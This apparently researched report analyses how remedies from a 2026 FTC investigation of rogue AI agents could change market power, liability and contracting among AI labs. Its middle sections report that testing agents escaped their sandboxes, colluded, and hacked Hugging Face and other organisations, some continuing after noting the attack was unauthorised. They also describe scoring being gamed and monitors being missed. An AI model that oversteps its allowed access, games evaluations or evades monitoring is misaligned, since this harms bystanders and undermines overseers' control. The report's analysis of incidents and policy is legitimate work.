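# Could remedies from the 2026 FTC investigation of rogue AI agents change market power among AI companies?

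## The investigations and the question about market power

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices and, alongside the Justice Department, enforces antitrust law. In 2026 it opened an investigation into OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and other AI companies over the risks their technology poses to consumers. State attorneys general, who enforce their states' consumer protection laws, began their own inquiries and lawsuits. Much of the alarm was about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that more than 1,000 of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This was a rogue-agent incident, meaning one in which an agent acts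 outside the limits its operator set.

An investigation of this kind can end in a remedy, which is whatever a court, an agency or a settlement requires a company to do or pay after an alleged violation. A remedy for rogue agents might require a company to compensate victims, hire outside testers, keep records of what its agents do, or redesign a model. All of these cost money, and some would change the product that customers buy, so a remedy meant to improve safety could also change the market power of OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals. Because the FTC has not yet imposed a remedy, it is unclear whether the change could be large enough to matter or which companies it would favour.

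The question has some urgency because the Trump administration wants lawsuits, and no new rules, to keep AI safe, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026), although experts doubt that existing US law covers rogue agents and Congress is drafting bills. A general rule would bind every AI company at once, while liability reaches companies one at a time, in whatever order they are sued. Liability also leaves open which company pays, and Eastland (2026) expected conflicts over this in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. The candidates include the developer, which trains a model, and the deployer, which uses an agent built on it.

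The National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026) appeared in late July, before the FTC's investigation became public. It lists four sources of scrutiny for AI companies: the Justice Department, the FTC, the state attorneys general and Congress. They apply old laws under theories that overlap and sometimes conflict. The Justice Department can prosecute an AI company and can also side with the industry against a state's AI law.

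### The FTC investigation so far

FTC officials' accounts of when the investigation began do not quite match. A spokesperson said the agency opened it in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official told the New York Post on 30 September that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had started it "a few weeks ago". The same official said it began before the Hugging Face incident, which would mean July at the latest, according to *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026). The order has some bearing on remedies, because if the investigation began before the incident, the FTC had a wider subject in mind than rogue agents, and any settlement might deal largely with other issues.

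The FTC confirmed the investigation on 30 September. The day before, the heads of several AI companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, and President Trump had spoken in favor of self-regulation. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called the investigation the first major US regulatory action since reports of rogue AI began.

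Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, named METR alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies what advanced AI systems can do and how they behave. CBS News reported only that the FTC planned to request information from METR. That is a weaker claim, because an agency often requests evidence from organisations it does not suspect of wrongdoing.

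On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. These civil subpoenas compel documents, written answers or testimony, and often come before a lawsuit. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations later and to make top executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but would not comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC", as quoted in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

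The request for marketing materials makes sense under the law the FTC is applying, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices and unfair methods of competition. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company could meet that test if it advertised its agents as secure while its own tests showed otherwise, and the National Law Review article warned AI companies to expect comparisons between their public claims and internal records. Unfairness is harder to prove. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or to competition must not outweigh the injury, so competition is part of the legal test even before anyone considers a remedy.

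Commentators disagree about how well either idea fits a rogue-agent incident. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, an opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan argued that consumer protection liability covers what autonomous agents do, while criminal hacking laws may not. Zweifel-Keegan also noted that Ferguson once took a narrow view of Section 5. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented from a consent order (a settlement in which a company accepts binding duties, usually without admitting a violation) against Rytr, which sold a writing tool that could produce fake reviews. Ferguson objected to punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool. That objection is weaker where a lab's own agents broke into another company during the lab's tests. However, MLex (2026), a legal news service, found observers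 of the state investigations divided over whether consumer protection law suits internal testing of products that nobody has sold to a consumer.

In the latest public step, on 26 October, the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. That same day, Anthropic was pitching investors on one of the largest stock market listings in history. Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the company told investors the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It also warned them that it would probably continue to receive more than its share of government scrutiny.

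Neither warning proves much, because a company selling shares has good reason to list whatever might go wrong. Investors can sue over a risk it left out. Still, Anthropic's lawyers evidently thought a remedy might affect the model itself. The complaint about disproportionate scrutiny is harder to assess. Anthropic was the only company the FTC named, but the spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony.

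By early December 2026, no FTC lawsuit, settlement or order had become public, and the agency had not told the companies to change anything. "We're not telling them to stop," the senior official had told the New York Post in September. A Chinese-language report by 杨 for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度，官员称不会妨碍AI主导地位*, gives the official's remarks more fully. The official said that the FTC was not asking for changes because it was still investigating, and that it wanted the United States to stay dominant in AI and did not want the investigation to interfere with that. The official added that existing law was sufficient and that the agency did not need to wait for Congress.

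These remarks describe only the inquiry's stage at the time, so they leave room for a remedy later. They also suggest which remedies the agency would be reluctant to seek. An order that stopped a leading American lab from training or selling models would be hard to reconcile with the official's stated aim, while payments, audits and reporting duties would be easier. This inference rests on one anonymous official's comments, and the agency's view could change after another serious incident. The FTC also appears to be preparing for substantial work. Its technology office was recruiting staff for the investigation, according to the Wallstreetcn report, and Trump had hinted on Fox News that violations would go quickly to the Justice Department.

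### Market power and how economists measure concentration

Market power is a firm's ability to keep prices or terms better for itself than competition would allow. A bakery on a street with five bakeries has little of it, because customers who dislike a price increase can walk next door. Size alone does not give a firm market power, since even a very large company may have to match every price cut if its customers can switch easily. A small company may charge what it likes if nobody else makes what it sells.

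For AI agents, contract terms may matter as much as price. The law decides who initially bears the loss when an agent deletes a database or enters somebody else's network, but a developer and a deployer can change that by contract. A developer with several close rivals may have to accept part of the risk to win the sale, while one without close rivals can leave all of it with the customer. The effect of liability rules therefore depends partly on how much competition developers face.

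Economists cannot observe market power directly, and they often begin with concentration, the extent to which a few firms make most of the sales. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. A market with a single seller scores 100² = 10,000, and one with a hundred equal sellers scores 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Take an imaginary market in which five firms hold 35, 25, 20, 10 and 10 per cent of sales. The index is

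35² + 25² + 20² + 10² + 10² = 1,225 + 625 + 400 + 100 + 100 = 2,450.

The 2023 merger guidelines from the FTC and the Justice Department classify a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The table shows the same imaginary market after three changes, with shares in per cent.

| Change | A | B | C | D | E | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2,450 |
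| A loses 10 points to B | 25 | 35 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2,450 |
| A loses 5 points each to D and E | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 2,100 |
| E closes and its customers spread in proportion | 38.9 | 27.8 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 0 | about 2,900 |

If A and B swap market shares, the index stays the same, even though both companies' positions have changed. A remedy could therefore matter a great deal to OpenAI or Anthropic without changing how concentrated the market is. The closure of one small firm, by contrast, adds about 450 points to the index, even though the leader has lost no customers to a competitor.

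### The market for advanced AI

Applying the index to AI requires defining the market, which could reasonably be subscriptions to chatbots, sales of model access to software developers, or sales of finished agents to businesses. Sales through cloud companies also complicate the calculation, because a lab may count the whole price the customer pays or only the part it keeps.

Market share is hardest to measure for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A business that runs one on its own computers may pay the developer nothing, and an index based on revenue would then give that developer a share of zero. But the free model still limits what other companies can charge, so the index would tend to overstate the market power of the labs that sell access, at least for tasks that the free models do well.

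Only a few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable AI models. The FTC has named two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, throughout. They compete with Google, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their money from AI sales and investors, whereas Google and Meta can pay for AI research with advertising revenue. An order of the same size would probably burden each company differently.

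Chairman Ferguson said at the Technology Policy Institute's Aspen Forum that competition among developers of large language models already looked healthy, and pointed to nearly weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Broadband Breakfast. Frequent releases are reasonable evidence of rivalry, because a lab whose model falls behind can catch up with its next one, and customers who can switch models need not accept bad terms for long. They are weaker evidence that newcomers can compete, since all four companies he named were already established.

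The market is harder for newcomers. *FTC focus enforcers study AI innovation and entrenchment*, an article from the law firm Proskauer, lists advanced chips, specialised engineers, immense sets of training data and access to large cloud systems as requirements for a competitive model. The capital costs alone can keep companies out. The article also describes a network effect, in which more users make a model better and the better model attracts more users. This effect depends on whether the developer can learn from what its users do, which varies with privacy settings and contracts. The point about capital is hard to dispute, and it means that a handful of companies can compete fiercely while the market stays nearly closed to others.

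Ferguson told the Aspen audience that existing monopolies in chips, energy and construction might use their market power to squeeze the AI developers that buy from them. If these suppliers hold the market power, an order against an AI lab would not change that, and might even weaken the lab's bargaining position with them. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Ferguson also has doubts about AI companies that ask for safety rules while seeking exemptions from antitrust law.

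### How a remedy could change market power

A remedy could burden only some firms, because a consent order binds only the company that signs it. If the FTC required OpenAI to test every new agent for three months before release, customers might leave for rivals, which bring out models almost every week. Concentration would fall if those customers went to smaller developers, but if they went to another large lab, the market would have a new leader and the same concentration, much as in the second row of the table. The effect depends largely on how many companies end up under similar duties, and the FTC has said that it will send demands to more organisations. The government can also impose duties on every company at once. In the week before the subpoenas, the president's Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, announced that the whole industry must report incidents and fix them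 immediately.

A remedy that treats all firms alike could still cost small firms proportionally more, because some compliance costs are fixed, meaning they are about the same for a small firm as for a large one. In an invented example, if audits and record-keeping cost $20 million a year, a lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20 per cent. The National Law Review article advises AI companies to do this kind of work, including mapping their products and data flows, checking their public claims against internal evidence, evaluating their testing and human oversight, and preparing for inquiries from several governments. It observes that start-ups often build such systems piece by piece, after product development and fundraising, and that a start-up may trigger obligations in states whose laws it has never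 looked at. If some start-ups gave up or sold themselves to a larger company, the market would move towards the last row of the table.

The last way a remedy could change market power is by affecting customers' trust. A business that wants to give an agent access to its email, code or bank account cannot easily tell how the agent will behave, so it relies on the agent's reputation and on what outsiders say about it. A public order describing a lab's failures could drive such customers away. But if the order brought in an independent assessor whose approval competitors lacked, it might reassure customers instead and let the lab charge more for an approved agent. One complication is that METR, an organisation that might vouch for AI systems, is itself due to receive questions from the FTC.

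A single order can have more than one of these effects, and they may work against each other. An audit requirement imposed on OpenAI alone would raise its costs but might also make its agents easier to sell to cautious customers. If those customers then demanded the same audit from every supplier, small companies that the FTC had never investigated would also have to pay the fixed cost of an audit.

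## The Hugging Face breach and who is liable for it

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program and bring back a hidden piece of text, called the flag, as proof. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Both barriers failed, and by 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

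### What the agents did and what OpenAI missed

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from the AI safety organization Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some news coverage reported more than 1,000 attackers, which is closer to the number of agents that used the message board.

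Many of the agents had tasks that could not be completed. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to produce the flags without doing the exercises, but wrongly inferred that the scoring program would reject flags obtained that way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI put more weight on their search for ready-made solutions. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how the flags were obtained.

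According to a separate technical report from OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for several internal systems. They also copied some private data into datasets that anyone could open. They went from their first foothold on a single server to administrator-level access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

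Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed its part. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. It had closed the flaws and reported the incident to law enforcement, and was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data.

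Hugging Face says it first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim's investigation from an attack. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. If a remedy made such filters stricter, more security teams might switch too, and the frontier labs would lose that business to free models.

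OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its commercial products from helping with dangerous hacking, because the test was supposed to measure what the models could do without them. It also was not running its automated monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning and raise an alarm. That is harder to justify, because a monitor that only watches would not have affected the measurement. OpenAI said that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is good evidence that monitoring can work, but weaker evidence that it would have worked in July, because by August OpenAI knew what to look for.

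OpenAI had also had warnings. One of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity brought down an internal service on 4 July. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the breach. It did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, after they had also broken into one of its research clusters.

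METR did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. If anything, this makes the account more credible, because a company facing lawsuits has little reason to invent evidence against itself. METR's own findings have other limits. OpenAI could redact them, although METR reported no important redactions beyond those it marked. The researchers also had to rely on AI agents they described as often unreliable, because there was so much data.

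Because of the breach, OpenAI paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. No regulator had ordered the delay. Rivals release new models so often that such a delay can hurt a lab's position more than a fine.

### Anthropic's incidents and the testing vendor

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. Irregular, a company that tests frontier models for security risks, had built the test environment. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

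In the most damaging incident, Claude was supposed to attack a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. It attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another incident, a model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further. In the last incident, the model stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

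Anthropic at first described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models. It changed its mind on 9 September, when it disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and reported that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. Its researchers had replayed parts of the malicious-software incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous.

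The revision could affect who pays. If a badly configured test caused the harm, much of the blame belongs to Irregular, but if the model ignored signs of real harm, the company that trained it is responsible. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the same model also took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately given it internet access. That case makes the misconfiguration look less important.

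Irregular accepted part of the blame. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, it said its engineers had checked the fictional company's name but missed a little-known website. It also said that labs usually want results within 48 to 72 hours, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Several labs relied on Irregular. Models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with the company, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The Hugging Face breach was separate because OpenAI ran that test on its own infrastructure.

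### Who could have prevented the harm

At least four kinds of company could prevent a rogue-agent incident or limit the damage. The developer can train a model to stop when a task is impossible, monitor it, and shut it down after a warning. A testing vendor can check that the test environment is sealed. The deployer decides which accounts and systems an agent may use, and whether a person must approve risky actions. The breached host, the company whose systems the agent enters, can fix its own security weaknesses.

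OpenAI was both developer and deployer in the Hugging Face breach, so the case is probably simpler than most future ones will be. Hugging Face had flaws in its data processing, but the agents exploited weaknesses that nobody had known about. Some of the organisations in Anthropic's incidents had weak passwords or systems that required no login, so they might have to bear part of their own loss.

### The unfairness test, step by step

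To call OpenAI's conduct unfair under Section 5, the FTC would have to show that the conduct caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits of the conduct did not outweigh it. It would not have to prove that OpenAI intended harm.

Injury is the weak point in a case about the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face had to rebuild systems and replace credentials, but a technology company is not an obvious example of a consumer. Its users are a better fit, and the agents did read some users' private files, but neither company has reported that anyone lost money or had their identity stolen. The FTC would probably rely on the words "likely to cause" and argue that releasing thousands of hacking agents behind a barrier they can get through endangers the public even when the resulting damage is small. That argument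 is plausible, and each new incident strengthens it.

The FTC has a much stronger case on whether consumers could have avoided the injury. Hugging Face users could not have known about a test inside OpenAI, let alone opted out of it. The main exception is the handful of users who had left their credentials in a public dataset, where the agents found them. But a business that buys an agent can restrict what the agent may do and can choose another supplier, so the unfairness test protects bystanders better than it protects deployers.

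The size of the benefits depends on how the FTC defines the practice. If the practice is testing whether models can hack, the benefits are large, because a lab that never ran such tests would release models without knowing how dangerous they were. If it is running those tests without a monitor and continuing after an alert, the benefits are only some saved computing and a few days. The FTC should choose the second, narrower definition, which also suggests a narrower remedy: an order requiring monitoring and clear rules for stopping a test, without restricting the tests themselves.

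The FTC's recent record counts against a broad theory of liability. Ferguson's objection to the Rytr order became the agency's position when it set the order aside on 22 December 2025. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the FTC concluded that the original case had not met the requirements of Section 5. The FTC acted on its own initiative, which it had done only once or twice in two decades, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) took the decision as a sign that the FTC would not restrict AI tools just because someone could misuse them. OpenAI's lawyers will surely cite Rytr, even though no outside user misused OpenAI's agents.

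The same test could apply to the other parties. Irregular left open a connection that the public could not see, so avoidability would again favour the FTC, and a simple check would have cost little. A breached host like Hugging Face is a more traditional defendant, since the FTC has often used Section 5 against companies that failed to protect the data they held. Hugging Face would have a fair defence, because its security flaws were unknown and it found the intruder itself. A deployer's liability would depend on whether it gave an agent more access than the job required.

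### Negligence and product liability

Private lawsuits would most likely rest on negligence, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. A plaintiff must show that a company failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that the failure caused a loss. Victims, their customers and shareholders might sue, and the defendants might then sue each other.

Foreseeability is usually hard to prove with a new technology, but OpenAI's own timeline supplies much of the evidence. In May its staff saw agents reach the internet, and in June they traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test. After July, any lab will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen such a breach. The duty of care may therefore become stricter for labs whose accidents happen later, even if no legislature or regulator acts.

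Damages are a bigger obstacle. Many American courts limit negligence claims for financial losses that don't stem from injury or property damage, and most of the losses here are of that kind. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has also said he has no plans to sue. If victims who depend on the labs commercially prefer not to go to court, government cases will do more to settle who pays.

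Irregular could also face a negligence claim, and would probably reply that Anthropic could have found the open connection itself. A deployer that gave an agent an administrator's password for a task that did not need one would be in a worse position. A breached host can sue over the intrusion, but its own customers can also sue it for losing their data. In many states, a court would reduce the host's compensation if it had been careless.

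Product liability fits the Hugging Face breach poorly. It lets the buyer of a defective product, and often a bystander, recover compensation from the manufacturer, sometimes without proving carelessness. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, but without the safeguards that customers receive. In its own later experiments, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it added ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. If that result holds up, it is a strong defence for the product as sold.

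The doctrine will matter more when a business buys an agent that causes damage. The business can sue the developer over a defective design or a missing warning, much as a shop can sue the manufacturer of a faulty appliance it sold. Courts still disagree about whether software counts as a product for such claims, so an early ruling that it does could shift much of the cost from deployers to developers.

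### Hacking law and the problem of intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, allows prosecutors to bring charges and some victims to sue. A person who broke into Hugging Face as the agents did would be an obvious target. But the law covers someone who "intentionally" gains access without permission. OpenAI's employees intended to run a test, and there is no evidence that any of them intended to enter Hugging Face.

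Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised this problem at a Senate hearing on rogue AI in September. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ohm agreed that agents' actions are not independent of the people who create them, but testified that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly equipped to extend liability to autonomous agents. Some agents wrote that the attack was unauthorised and then continued it. That looks like intent, but a court cannot hold an agent liable as a person, and the law does not specify how to attribute the agent's reasoning to the company.

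A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI knew by June what its agents were doing and let them continue. That would show carelessness and perhaps recklessness, but the statute requires intent. According to the Independent Tribune, no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program causes the intrusion. In the closest ruling, on 5 August, a federal appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that agents from Perplexity, an AI search company, had broken the hacking law by entering customers' Amazon accounts. Those agents were working for the customers, so the ruling offers little guidance on an agent that no user sent.

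This gap makes the FTC more important, because Section 5 does not require intent and the agency can act where a victim's hacking claim would fail. A hacking judgment, however, would have warned every lab at once. If Congress closes the gap, liability will fall more evenly across the labs.

### Can a company blame its agent?

Ferguson rejects the idea that an agent acted on its own. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he said that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He suspects that companies describe agents in human terms to escape liability. WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) summarised his position as holding accountable both the people who build AI and those who deploy it.

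California has put a similar idea into law with Assembly Bill 316, under which a defendant that developed or used an AI system cannot escape liability by blaming the technology itself. The statute does not make anyone liable automatically. A company can still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury or that others share the responsibility, so disputes will probably shift from whether any company is responsible to which one is. California has also sued OpenAI over the breach.

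Ferguson's comparison is flawed because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the attack fell outside the task OpenAI gave them. A better comparison might be a guard dog that escapes from a yard, where the owner may have to pay because he kept a dangerous animal behind a weak fence. By that reasoning OpenAI would still be liable, but because of inadequate precautions, and a company that took every reasonable precaution could avoid liability.

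Ferguson's view is also less clear about who should pay when one company makes an agent and another uses it. We normally blame the person who swings a hammer, not the company that made it. Taken literally, the comparison would put most of the liability on deployers, which would benefit the frontier labs and match Ferguson's own reasoning in the Rytr case. If he means that developers should also be liable for their customers' agents, he needs a further argument, because a customer's instructions and permissions may have caused the harm.

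Another, more practical objection is that if liability follows disclosure, the most candid labs will bear costs that their less candid competitors avoid. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and the organisations it reached had noticed nothing. A lab that had never looked would have had nothing to disclose. METR said that, while drafting its report, it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside researchers to investigate serious incidents. Unlike an order against one company, a duty on every lab to search for and report incidents would reduce the disadvantage of being candid.

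### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

One economic approach to choosing between developer and deployer is to place liability on whichever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, regardless of who deserves blame. That company will then find it worthwhile to prevent the harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this idea famous in the 1970s. Which company should be liable can change with the size of the companies.

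Suppose each business using an agent faces a 1 per cent chance per year of an incident that costs outsiders $2 million, so the expected loss is $20,000 per business per year. The developer can prevent 80 per cent of incidents with a monitoring system that costs $4 million a year, however many customers it has. Or each customer can prevent the same share by restricting the agent and checking its work, at $15,000 a year. The numbers are invented, and the table assumes that only one of the two precautions is needed.

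| Yearly amount | Large developer, 1,000 customers | Small developer, 100 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with no precautions | $20 million | $2 million |
| Loss that either precaution prevents | $16 million | $1.6 million |
| Cost of the developer's monitoring | $4 million | $4 million |
| Cost of the customers' precautions | $15 million | $1.5 million |

The large developer should act, since it can prevent $16 million of harm for $4 million, while its customers would have to spend $15 million. For the small developer, the same monitoring would cost more than the harm it prevents. Its customers, the deployers, can prevent the harm for slightly less than the loss they avoid, so in that case prevention is cheapest when they do it.

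A rule that always made developers pay for harm would favour the large developer. It would spend $4 million on monitoring and expect to pay another $4 million for the incidents that still happened, or $8,000 per customer in total. The small developer would do better to skip monitoring and pay for the harm, at $20,000 per customer. If deployers were liable instead and took their own precautions, each would expect to spend $19,000 whichever developer it chose. That would remove the small developer's disadvantage but waste money at the large developer, where central monitoring would be far cheaper.

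Real monitoring is only partly a fixed cost. OpenAI said it was devoting much more computing power to monitoring. That expense grows with the amount of work the agents do, which would narrow the gap between the two developers. Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the malicious-software incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as not real. A small developer might also rent monitoring from someone else. But unless monitoring costs fall almost in proportion to the number of customers, developer liability will weigh more heavily on small companies.

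Liability for the Hugging Face breach is fairly easy to assign to OpenAI, which designed the test, owned the monitors and received the warnings. It could have prevented the harm far more easily than Hugging Face could have found flaws that nobody knew about. Liability for Anthropic's incidents is less clear, because Irregular could have closed the internet connection, and Anthropic could have checked it or told Claude which systems were off limits. Anthropic acknowledged that measures on either side might have prevented the incidents. When two companies could each have easily taken precautions, making only one liable gives the other less reason to take them, so a court might reasonably divide the liability.

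### How contracts can move the cost to customers

A contract usually shifts liability through a disclaimer, in which the seller refuses responsibility for certain losses, or an indemnity, in which one party promises to reimburse the other for claims. In the example above, a victim might win $2 million from the developer, which might then collect that amount from its customer under an indemnity. The victim can still sue the developer because the victim never signed the contract, but the developer loses money only if the customer cannot pay.

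In theory, this should matter little when the customer understands the risk and can choose another developer. Such a customer should demand a lower price for taking on the risk, and if the developer can prevent the harm more cheaply, both sides gain by leaving the risk with the developer. A small business that clicks through standard terms neither understands the risk nor has another developer to choose, so it may pay the high price and carry the risk as well.

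Lawyers who represent customers have begun to object to vendors' disclaimers of responsibility. In *“Rogue” AI Agents*, the law firm Hunton advised buyers to define what an agent may do, require human approval for sensitive actions, and secure rights to audits and prompt notice of incidents. Hunton argued that a vendor should not be able to sell an agent as ready for business use while disclaiming meaningful responsibility for its unauthorised actions. Doing so might also count as deceptive under Section 5, and a settlement could plausibly restrict the practice.

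Hunton also warned customers about their own exposure. In one part of the Hugging Face attack, an agent got in through a poorly secured application published by a customer of the cloud company Modal, while Modal's own platform stayed secure. A customer that configures its systems carelessly may face more exposure from that carelessness than from the vendor's disclaimer.

Another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, focused on evidence. The company that causes an incident usually has the best record of it, but may not examine that record until forced to. The firm therefore advised businesses to ask vendors to notify them of any incident that spreads from the vendor's systems to theirs, and to keep logs they can use to distinguish an agent's activity from ordinary automated traffic. Without such evidence, a generous indemnity may be hard to use.

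Large customers are more likely to get these terms than small ones, and large developers are better able to offer them. A promise to cover $50 million of damage is worth far more from a company with billions in revenue than from a start-up that would go bankrupt before paying, unless an insurer backs the start-up's promise. Customers who insist on indemnities after rogue-agent incidents may therefore move towards the biggest labs, even though two of those labs caused the incidents.

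## What earlier FTC orders made technology companies do

FTC orders mostly govern how a company runs its business after an incident, often for 20 years, while lawsuits and contracts mostly settle who pays for it. The agency has not yet issued an order on AI agents, but it has issued many to companies that failed to protect data or used software carelessly. Those orders are the best available guide to what the agency might require of OpenAI or Anthropic.

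### From investigation to order

The October 2026 demands were an early step. A company that objects to a civil investigative demand can ask the FTC's commissioners to narrow or cancel it (FTC, 2025). If the company still refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

The commissioners can issue a complaint once they have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. Many companies settle at this point by signing a consent order and giving up the right to challenge it in court. The FTC then takes public comments for 30 days before deciding whether to make the order final.

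A company that fights the complaint goes before an administrative law judge inside the FTC. Either side can appeal to the commissioners, who brought the case, and the company can then appeal to a federal court. The process can take years.

The FTC can also go directly to a federal court for an injunction, which would be the quickest way to stop a lab's tests after a serious incident. But the agency must have reason to believe that the company is breaking the law or is about to. A lab that had already paused its tests and repaired its sandboxes could argue that neither was true.

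### When the FTC can collect money

Section 5 of the FTC Act carries no fine for a first violation. The FTC can usually seek a civil penalty only if a company has breached an existing FTC order, or a rule or statute that provides for penalties, and a court has to impose it. No FTC rule deals with rogue agents, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to be under an earlier order. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites ABC News as noting that FTC investigations can result in civil penalties, which is true in general but misleading here.

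If OpenAI signed a consent order and later broke it, it could face a civil penalty of a little over $50,000 per violation at 2025 rates, and a failure that affected many users might count as many separate violations.

Refunds are also hard to obtain. The FTC used to seek an injunction and refunds for consumers in the same case, under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which concerned a payday lender, the Supreme Court held unanimously that Section 13(b) does not allow courts to award refunds. The decision overturned a $1.27 billion award that the FTC had won in the lower courts.

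Section 19 is the remaining route to refunds. Unless the company broke a rule, the FTC must first obtain a final administrative order and wait for any appeals to end. It must then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Leaving a test environment open to the internet is careless but hard to call dishonest. The FTC would have a stronger case against a lab that knowingly advertised an unsafe agent as safe. Companies can still agree to pay in a settlement, but they have had less reason to since *AMG*.

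The two companies the FTC has named are less exposed to fines than some of their rivals. Meta and Google have been under FTC privacy orders for more than a decade. If one of their agents leaked users' data in breach of those orders, the FTC could seek penalties immediately, whereas the same leak at Anthropic would probably lead to an order first.

### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

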